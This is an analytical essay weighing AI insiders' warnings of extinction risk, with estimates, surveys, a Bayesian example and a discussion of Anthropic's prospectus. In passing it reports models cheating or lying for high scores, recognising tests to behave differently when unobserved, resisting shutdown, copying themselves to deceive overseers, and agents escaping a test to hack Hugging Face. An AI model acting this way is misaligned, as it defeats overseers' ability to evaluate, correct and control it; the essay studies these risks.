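Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If he is right, the most worried people are those who see the most unreleased models and plans. But Marks gave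 no figures, and senior staff may be worried for reasons other than what they see at work. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were already worried about safety, so its longest-serving staff may have brought their fears with them. An anonymous staff survey broken down by seniority and length of service would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Paul Christiano came close to warning of an imminent high-level threat in the same week that VandeHei and Allen told their readers nobody was doing so. He used to run alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November he saw a reasonable chance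 that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short forecast an outlier. Most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years.

### The frominside.ai interviews

Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the website frominside.ai. Reuters reported on them on 29 September 2026, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". When he signed the June 2024 letter, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his own employers.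 The two statements are compatible because he was estimating the risk from the technology, not disclosing anything about a company.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

Palisade had released 12 of its 22 recorded interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic. Palisade concedes that the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some well-placed people hold these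 views, but not how common the views are.

### The argument in five premises

Insiders seldom set out the whole case in one place. Put together, their statements make an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems are taking over the work of AI research.
2. Their capabilities may then grow faster than people's understanding of them.
3. Nobody has a method that reliably aligns a system more capable than its makers.
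4. A misaligned system of that kind could resist correction.
5. People could die as a result, perhaps all of them.

### How far AI research is automated

The evidence of automation is strongest for writing code. Anthropic said in 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to a Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the doubling time had dropped to four months, which is an increase in yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to 8-fold.

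METR tried to measure progress directly, because more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, the company was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

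Sceptics answer that research also takes judgement about which questions are worth asking. TimesLIVE cites a Princeton-led study in which leading AI agents could do the engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. Recent mathematics weakens this objection. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and solving such a problem requires new ideas. Still, mathematicians had chosen that problem long before, and a proof is either right or wrong. The head of an AI laboratory has to choose among vague projects and may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

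Anthropic's staff data suggest that people still determine how fast work gets done. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

### Whether capability would outrun understanding

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines the idea using current evidence. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They estimate that once models match expert researchers, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. In one scenario, a year's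 worth of advances would take weeks.

They also call such an explosion far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they name, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. To illustrate how much slow training runs could matter, suppose that half the time in a research project goes on coding and analysis and half on waiting for models to train. An AI that did all the coding and analysis instantly would only double the pace. To fit a year's progress into weeks, it would also have to find ways of learning as much from far shorter training runs.

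The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* says that nobody knows how progress behaves when AI talent is plentiful and computing power is scarce, and gives self-improvement some chance of fizzling out and some chance of going "vertical".

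The insiders' argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, however. It would be enough for AI development to double its pace while research into how models work did not speed up. In a small sign of this problem, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. AI might equally speed up safety research, and the gap between capability and understanding need not widen if AI helps people understand models as much as it helps improve them. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since test scores quickly show whether a model has become more capable, but no comparable score shows whether anyone understands it.

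### Aligning a system more capable than its makers

Marks wrote that developers have ways to nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but nothing that robustly aligns them, according to Río Negro's *Otro trabajador de Anthropic alertó sobre el descontrol de la IA*. Pachocki, a fellow senior researcher at a rival company, had made a similar point days earlier, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

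The difficulty grows as systems become more capable, because training rewards whatever scores well. When a system knows more than its trainers, they cannot always tell a good answer from one that only looks good, and they may reward both. In three public lectures in November, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argued that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. He said that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise the cheating.

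Company executives reasonably respond that more powerful models also follow their users' intentions better most of the time, as Nolan reports. Hubinger himself rates the present danger as low. Perhaps nobody has a method for aligning superintelligence because nobody has needed one yet, and methods may improve along with the models.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, gives a reason to distrust that record. The researcher argues that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that developers are losing the ability to see how the models would behave unobserved. Coxon told Axios much the same and said he routinely met such behaviour in his work, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. If this is right, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they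 look, and the worry is hard to refute, because a model that behaves well might be aligned or might be hiding something. To find out, researchers would need evidence that does not come from tests the model can recognise, such as its behaviour in ordinary use or a reliable reading of its internal workings.

According to Marks, the companies plan to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to solve the problem themselves. This could work if the systems become useful for that research before they become dangerous, and if people can check the systems' work. If people cannot check it, they would be relying on the judgement of systems that may not be trustworthy. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail completely.

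### Why a misaligned system might resist correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is told only to make paperclips and turns all matter, including people, into them. The reasoning behind the story is that a machine cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and that more resources help with nearly any task. A capable system could therefore resist shutdown and gather resources without malice, whatever its final goal.

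The story assumes a machine that pursues one goal without limit, and a language model trained to follow instructions may be nothing like that. Some observations do support Bostrom's argument. The Los Angeles Times mentions research in which AI systems showed tendencies to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the intrusion unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, but he says the agents lacked the ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles. The episode is therefore better evidence that AI systems can temporarily escape human control than that they would resist efforts to regain it.

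Optimists also told the Los Angeles Times that even a very strong AI system would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. Christiano argued in his second lecture that shutting a system down is harder than it sounds. He expects advanced AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also describes the fear that a system could copy itself and deceive its overseers. To shut a system down, people would have to notice that something is wrong, know where every copy is running, and be willing to do without a system that may by then run much of their economy.

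### From loss of control to extinction

In September, Christiano distinguished between losing control of AI and the deaths that could follow. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and "then most people could die". The usual scenarios for such deaths involve engineered diseases, attacks on power and water supplies, or the seizure of weapons. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in November that systems emerging from rapid self-improvement could quickly develop new weapons and overpower humanity in a conflict.

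Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people, because it would mean reaching remote populations and overcoming survivors who had been warned. A system that needed people to maintain its power stations would also have a reason to keep some of them alive, at least until robots could do the work. Those who warn of extinction reply that a system could kill people without hating them, as a step towards some other goal, and that a superintelligence would not need human labour for long.

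Smaller disasters might also come first and frighten governments into acting. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI risks, some forecasters gave this as their reason for low estimates. Both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to respond. The last premise, that humanity would go extinct, has the least evidence. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still expect a catastrophe that humanity survives, or a future in which people live on but no longer control their own affairs.

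### The estimates side by side

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns against treating insiders' probabilities as answers to the same question, as press reports often do, because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some other catastrophe. Axios collected the figures from Hinton and Amodei. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* repeats a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI and notes that Irving gave no time frame. The survey of AI researchers comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the expert panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

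| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade |
| Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | no period reported |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | no period stated |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | no period reported |
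| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no period reported |
| Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | median 10%, mean 18% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | no period |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | if AI progress is rapid |
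| The same panel | median 0.08%, 1% and 2% by the same dates | the same | if AI progress is slow |

Amodei's 25 per cent and Hubinger's 10 per cent may not conflict, since things could go very badly without humanity going extinct. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies to a policy that he hopes nobody will follow. Definitions cannot explain the gap between Hubinger and the expert panel. The panel considered a broader outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, and assumed rapid progress, yet its median for the whole period to 2050 was half of what Hubinger gives to extinction alone by 2036. But the panel answered before the Hugging Face intrusion and the autumn's warnings, so its members may have changed their minds since.

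The survey of researchers is the fourth by AI Impacts, after rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome in both 2022 and 2023, and 10 per cent in the round of December 2024, published in September 2026. The mean rose only from 16.2 per cent in 2023 to 18.3, so the doubled median overstates the change. About one in ten of those invited replied. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts found its invitees through academic publications and the companies now publish less.

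Survey answers can depend more on who responds than on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent when the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and counting only the insiders who speak up introduces a similar bias.

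### What a 10 per cent chance means

A 10 per cent risk over ten years is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly rate. If the rate *r* is the same every year, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05 per cent a year. The same 10 per cent spread over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.14 per cent a year, and Williams's 70 per cent over three years is about 33 per cent a year.

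Hubinger thinks the risk is low now and would come with superintelligence, so he does not appear to believe in a constant rate. As an illustration, if superintelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade and all the danger came from it, an overall risk of 10 per cent would mean a 20 per cent risk once it arrives.

Small disagreements about the premises can also produce very different overall estimates. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, gets a 33 per cent chance of disaster. At 63 per cent each, the result is about 10 per cent, and at 40 per cent each, it is about 1 per cent.

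These figures are personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone expects an event, much like the odds at which they would bet. They can't be calculated from past cases, as an airline's crash rate can, because there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Events are also unlikely to prove them wrong, since humanity's survival to 2036 would be consistent with both Hubinger's 10 per cent and a sceptic's 0.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute does score its forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr carried in Greek, but skill at those questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

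Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2022, researchers gave a median probability of 10 per cent for extinction through loss of control but 5 per cent for extinction from AI in general, although the specific outcome cannot be likelier than the general one that includes it. In the latest round, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect that every occupation could be automated until 2098. Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

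Asking AI models is not an independent check. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 of them the AI Impacts question and concluded that their answers probably echo published polls and other training data.

### Researchers who doubt the threat

Most of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 worried more about how people might use AI and its effects on society than about losing control of it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected harm. But few dismissed the insiders' fear entirely. When asked whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30 per cent found it very plausible, 33 per cent somewhat plausible and only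 8 per cent not at all plausible. The poll is small, and a "major risk" can fall far short of extinction.

Some doubts concern the technology. Just over half of those polled thought that AI with the general abilities of a well-trained person would require a fundamental breakthrough, though 22 per cent thought it already existed. The OpenAI researcher who wrote *Personal Statement on AI Risk* concedes that critics "do have a point". Current models need far more data than people do to become competent, and their test scores may be high partly because tests cannot easily imitate the surprises of the real world. The researcher no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much, because a system could learn inefficiently and still become very good at steering events. Astral Codex Ten, however, allows that AI able to do most office work may not arrive until after 2045, a view it associates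 with the team behind "AI as Normal Technology".

Optimists also point out that nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug all inspired predictions of disaster, and that people adjusted and fixed problems as they arose. This record supports confidence in human adaptation, but programmers dealt with Y2K because they took the warnings seriously and had a fixed deadline and a known repair. Insiders say they have no repair for superintelligence, and they fear that a first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

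A more basic objection is that the question is ill-posed. It combines extinction with loss of power, depends on a vaguely defined future machine and calls for a precise number where there is no data. Sceptics can fairly refuse to answer it. Their refusal does not make the risk zero, and even a very small probability would matter if it were sound. Taken literally, the expert panel's lowest estimate, a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 that AI kills a tenth of humanity, implies an expected toll of about 640,000 people. A sceptic can reply that this toll is as much a guess as the probability behind it, and that the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster. The case for a particular precaution then depends on the evidence for each separate premise, and on what would be lost by taking it if those premises were false.

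## How much an insider's warning should count as evidence

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, so people tend to judge the forecaster instead. They then need to find out whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker is well placed to know, and whether the warning is true. Public arguments about insiders often treat these as one question. Some people conclude that the danger is real because a researcher gave up a fortune, or that it is invented because a chief executive is about to sell shares.

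### Sincerity, position and truth

Giving something up is good evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI equity so he could criticise the company, and Jacob Coxon says he left Anthropic before his equity vested. Assurances are weaker evidence. According to The Jerusalem Post, staff who spoke to Palisade Research said their fears were sincere and not marketing, but someone engaged in marketing would say that too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more candid in the same series, encouraging viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania.

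People also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so it matters what the speaker could have seen. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, employees work with models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months ahead. Their advantage over outsiders may grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best coding and research systems for their own use.

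Insiders' access helps them judge what the next models can do. It helps much less with forecasting extinction, which also depends on how governments react and how well defences hold. Coxon's work on pretraining gave him a close view of how models gain their abilities, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Working close to the technology can also distort judgement. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with people who talk about whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Someone in that position might notice a real danger early, or might mistake their friends' mood for evidence.

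Sincere people with good access also disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving have both worked at Google DeepMind, and Irving's estimate of the chance of extinction is several times the minimum Nanda gives.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

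Writers in business magazines and on the left have argued that fear sells AI. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking record valuations need investors to think their technology is the most powerful in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

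Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are meant to win favourable rules. TVW reports their argument that doomsday talk could lead to regulation that suits the technology giants. Compulsory tests and licences would be a minor expense for a company worth a trillion dollars but could put a start-up out of business. LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. But people who play down the risk can have commercial motives too. Field and colleagues note that Meta has favoured releasing its models openly. Strict safety rules could have made that harder while LeCun worked there.

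If the warnings were mainly marketing, they should come mostly from people who gain when a company's value rises, and they should cluster around fundraising. They should also focus more on the technology's future power than on its present faults, and present the speaker's own company as the safest one to build it. Executives' statements fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft registration for a share sale. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that month. But Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years, so the share sale cannot be the whole explanation.

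Employees' statements fit badly with the idea that the warnings are a sales campaign. Coxon accused his own employers of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which a sales department would not want him to say. In posts quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Coxon also says that executives soften their fears for the press, which a sales campaign would not have them do. Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, but they can see some of the political results. Axios reported that the companies feared losing control of the politics of AI, and within two days of Coxon's resignation members of both US parties were calling for guardrails.

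That reaction also counts against the idea that employees give these warnings to help their companies win favourable rules. TechCentral.ie cites a Reuters report that the biggest AI companies want less regulation, or want to shape the rules as governments write them. A company with that aim might benefit from mild public concern, but a panic could lead to a ban.

Serazio makes a more cautious claim than many who call the warnings marketing. He writes that they are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising. Evidence that a speaker made personal sacrifices can't refute this, because the claim is about the effect of the words, not the speaker's motive. For the same reason, the claim doesn't give grounds to think that a speaker is lying or that the danger is imaginary. His comparison of Coxon's posts with the March 2023 letter asking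 for a pause in AI development is also awkward, because few of the letter's signatories worked at the leading laboratories.

In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British minister Darren Jones noted that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype" before the companies sold shares. He wrote that governments must step in "either way". But they would have to do quite different things in each case, protecting investors from misleading claims if the warnings were hype and controlling what the companies build if the danger were real.

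### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's share prospectus is a useful test because the company had to state its fears in a legal document. Reuters saw a draft in late September 2026, and Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's rules require the statement to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it should have included.

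The law therefore gives a company much more reason to fear omitting a risk than including a remote one. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have advised including extinction even if managers thought it very unlikely, because an investor who has read the warning can hardly complain later that nobody gave one. Amodei had also warned of disaster so openly that he couldn't easily sign a prospectus that didn't mention it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already discussed on 10 September how the lawyers would word the passage, and a statement that everybody expects adds little to what people already knew.

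The State of AI, a small news site, argues that warning about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic, and had even been good for its brand, whereas a prospectus exposes the company to liability. This is a fair reply to the charge of pure marketing, but liability mainly discourages a company from understating risks, so it gives less assurance that Anthropic has not overstated them.

The warnings are unusually long. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, or 28 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave them 38 of 277 pages, or 14 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a business professor at the University of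 Florida, said that companies going public commonly list many risks, while David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

The famous phrase is hedged and comes without a probability. It applies to advanced AI built and run without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if someone misuses it or it is highly autonomous. More informative are the less quoted passages where Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and that AI-assisted progress could become too fast for it to evaluate new models. A company would not lightly make such admissions about its own methods while selling shares. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving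 models cast doubt on the company's ability to grow, and that small investors had every reason to question its path.

The filing does contain salesmanship. Anthropic writes that AI could change the world economy more than electricity or the internet did, and it presents the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers. So the filing is decent evidence that Anthropic's managers take the danger seriously, and good evidence that their lawyers are careful to disclose risks, but it is very weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

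### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Insiders who speak publicly are probably more alarmed than AI company employees are on average. People who worry about AI are more likely to join safety teams. Alarmed employees also have a reason to speak, while contented ones have little newsworthy to say and may not want to be seen defending their employer. Confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation narrow the gap by silencing some of the most worried employees, but nobody knows how large it is.

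Petitions only partly solve this. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 people had signed the July letter, too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics. But colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, feared for their careers or never opened the message.

A survey that covered whole workforces and that most people answered would help, but nobody appears to have published one for the frontier AI companies. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about concerns, reporting channels and barriers to speaking up. The results should be valuable on those subjects, but employees with a complaint will probably be the most eager to take part.

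The nearest substitutes are two surveys, and each has a flaw. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, sent two questions to about 117 people, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. That 38 per cent response rate is good, but he had approached people because they worked on long-term AI risk, so the sample was selective before anyone replied. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed a broader group, emailing 1,090 AI professionals and researchers, but only 10 per cent responded.

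Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including seven who worked at frontier AI companies and four who previously had. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. As with the alarm among Anthropic's senior staff, this difference could come from what company researchers see at work or from what they believed before they joined. The interviewers found some participants through suggestions from earlier ones and others through published work on AI self-improvement, so the group had thought about the subject more than most.

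The AI Impacts surveys come closest to addressing selection bias, although they cover researchers who publish, not employees specifically. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid people to respond. They also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm. This group's median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Portfolio reports that in the next round the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 responses after screening. Just over half of those who answered the question gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter at least 25 per cent. The fear therefore extends well beyond the insiders who speak up, but these surveys can't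 measure how common it is inside any one company.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can combine these considerations. The weight of a warning depends on how much more likely people would be to hear it if the danger were real than if it were not. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies are building something gravely dangerous. Before hearing any warnings, an outsider should give each company a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. Suppose also that insiders issue a general warning at 80 per cent of the dangerous companies and 60 per cent of the safe ones, because anxious people work at both. Insiders make specific, checkable disclosures at 40 per cent of the dangerous companies and, through error or malice, at 4 per cent of the safe ones.

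| What the outsider hears | Dangerous companies (of 100) | Safe companies (of 900) | Chance that the company is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning | 80 | 540 | 80 ÷ 620, about 13% |
| A specific, checkable disclosure | 40 | 36 | 40 ÷ 76, about 53% |

A general warning is much more common than a specific disclosure at dangerous companies, but it barely changes the estimate because it is nearly as common at safe ones. A specific disclosure is ten times as likely at a dangerous company as at a safe one. If someone checks the disclosure and confirms it, the estimate should rise further.

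The marketing objection and the selection problem both concern the 60 per cent figure. If companies encouraged frightening talk whether or not it was justified, general warnings might be as common at safe companies as at dangerous ones, in which case hearing one should leave an outsider's estimate of the danger at 10 per cent. The estimate should fall below 10 per cent only if warnings were more common at safe companies. So even if the marketing objection is entirely correct, it doesn't make a warning evidence of safety.

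Several warnings are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Ten independent general warnings about one company would raise the estimate from 10 to about 66 per cent, but if the ten people have read the same posts and talk to each other, their warnings might count for little more than one.

The absence of a specific disclosure is also evidence, and should lower the estimate from 10 to about 6.5 per cent. But if strict contracts suppress three-quarters of all disclosures, true and false alike, it should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent. A company with such contracts therefore loses most of the reassurance that its employees' silence would otherwise give.

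### Why people who fear the technology keep building it

Critics often ask why anyone who expects a serious chance of extinction would keep working on AI. Insiders have several answers, some better than others. If they had none, the obvious conclusion would be that they don't mean what they say.

The most common argument for continuing is the race with rivals. In a post reproduced in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". The argument works if rivals would continue anyway and be less careful. But every company can say this about the others, and they can't all be the most responsible. The argument also assumes that one company's restraint would achieve nothing. Irving disputes this. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that the companies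 exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. OpenAI has shown that some restraint is possible without an agreement. It told Ghaffary in September that it had recently slowed parts of its model development and paused certain internal training over safety concerns.

A second answer is that the benefits outweigh the risks. An essay by a psychologist in Down To Earth lists this among the industry's three main reasons, along with the race and the need to learn by building. This is a stronger argument for building AI eventually than for building it quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a five-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so even an AI that could have prevented every death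 during the delay would have saved only about 300 million. If the delay cut the risk by just one percentage point, it could lose more lives than it saved. Insiders who rely on the benefits therefore need a view on how much a delay would reduce the risk, and the people who would bear that risk have had no say in the decision.

The essay's third reason is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, just as nobody can fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Researchers did need actual language models to discover that models can recognise when they are being tested. But the argument only justifies building AI as fast as researchers learn from it, and it fails for any accident so bad that nobody could apply the lesson afterwards.

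Nanda's reason for staying is more personal. According to SMARTmania, he says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risks. That is a sound reason for a safety researcher whose replacement might be worse or less careful, but a poor one for someone whose job is making models more capable. It is also hard to test, because the person judging the value of the work is paid to do it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, shared the worry but left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

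Some insiders may not hold the belief very firmly. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", though that is one former colleague's impression. A few may not regard the outcome as a disaster. In an interview on a page by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a man who thought superintelligent AI deserved a future more than humans do. Sun did not think this view was common in the AI labs.

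## Whether commercial pressure has displaced safety work

The June 2024 letter said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, but it did not describe any company acting on them. Other insiders have made the more specific charge that managers sacrificed safety work when it got in the way of a launch date or revenue. Outsiders can test this charge because it concerns decisions that companies have already made. A decision supports the charge only if safety work conflicted with a launch date or revenue, managers knew about the conflict, and they sacrificed the safety work.

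### Three motives that look alike

Managers who cut safety work may do so to increase profit, because they fear that a less careful rival will build powerful AI first, or because they believe the work would achieve less than the safety staff think.

If profit is the main motive, a company is likely to cut safety work even when no rival is close, and to accept safety measures mainly when they are cheap or please customers. If managers mainly fear careless rivals, they are likely to slow down once rivals have to do the same, and to lobby for laws that bind every company. If managers sincerely disagree with the employees about the risk, they are likely to say the same things in private as in public, pay for the safety methods they prefer, and change course when new evidence appears. Budgets, internal messages and minutes of launch meetings could show which explanation is right in many cases,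 but the companies seldom publish them.

Profit and rivalry are hard to separate because a lead over competitors brings both money and influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best for the leading company. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". On this theory, an executive would try to stay ahead whether they cared only about safety or only about sales.

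Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the situation to the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing feared losing sales to its rival. AI executives say they also fear what a careless rival might build. That fear could justify moving quickly even at a company that made no money.

### What employees said in private before March 2024

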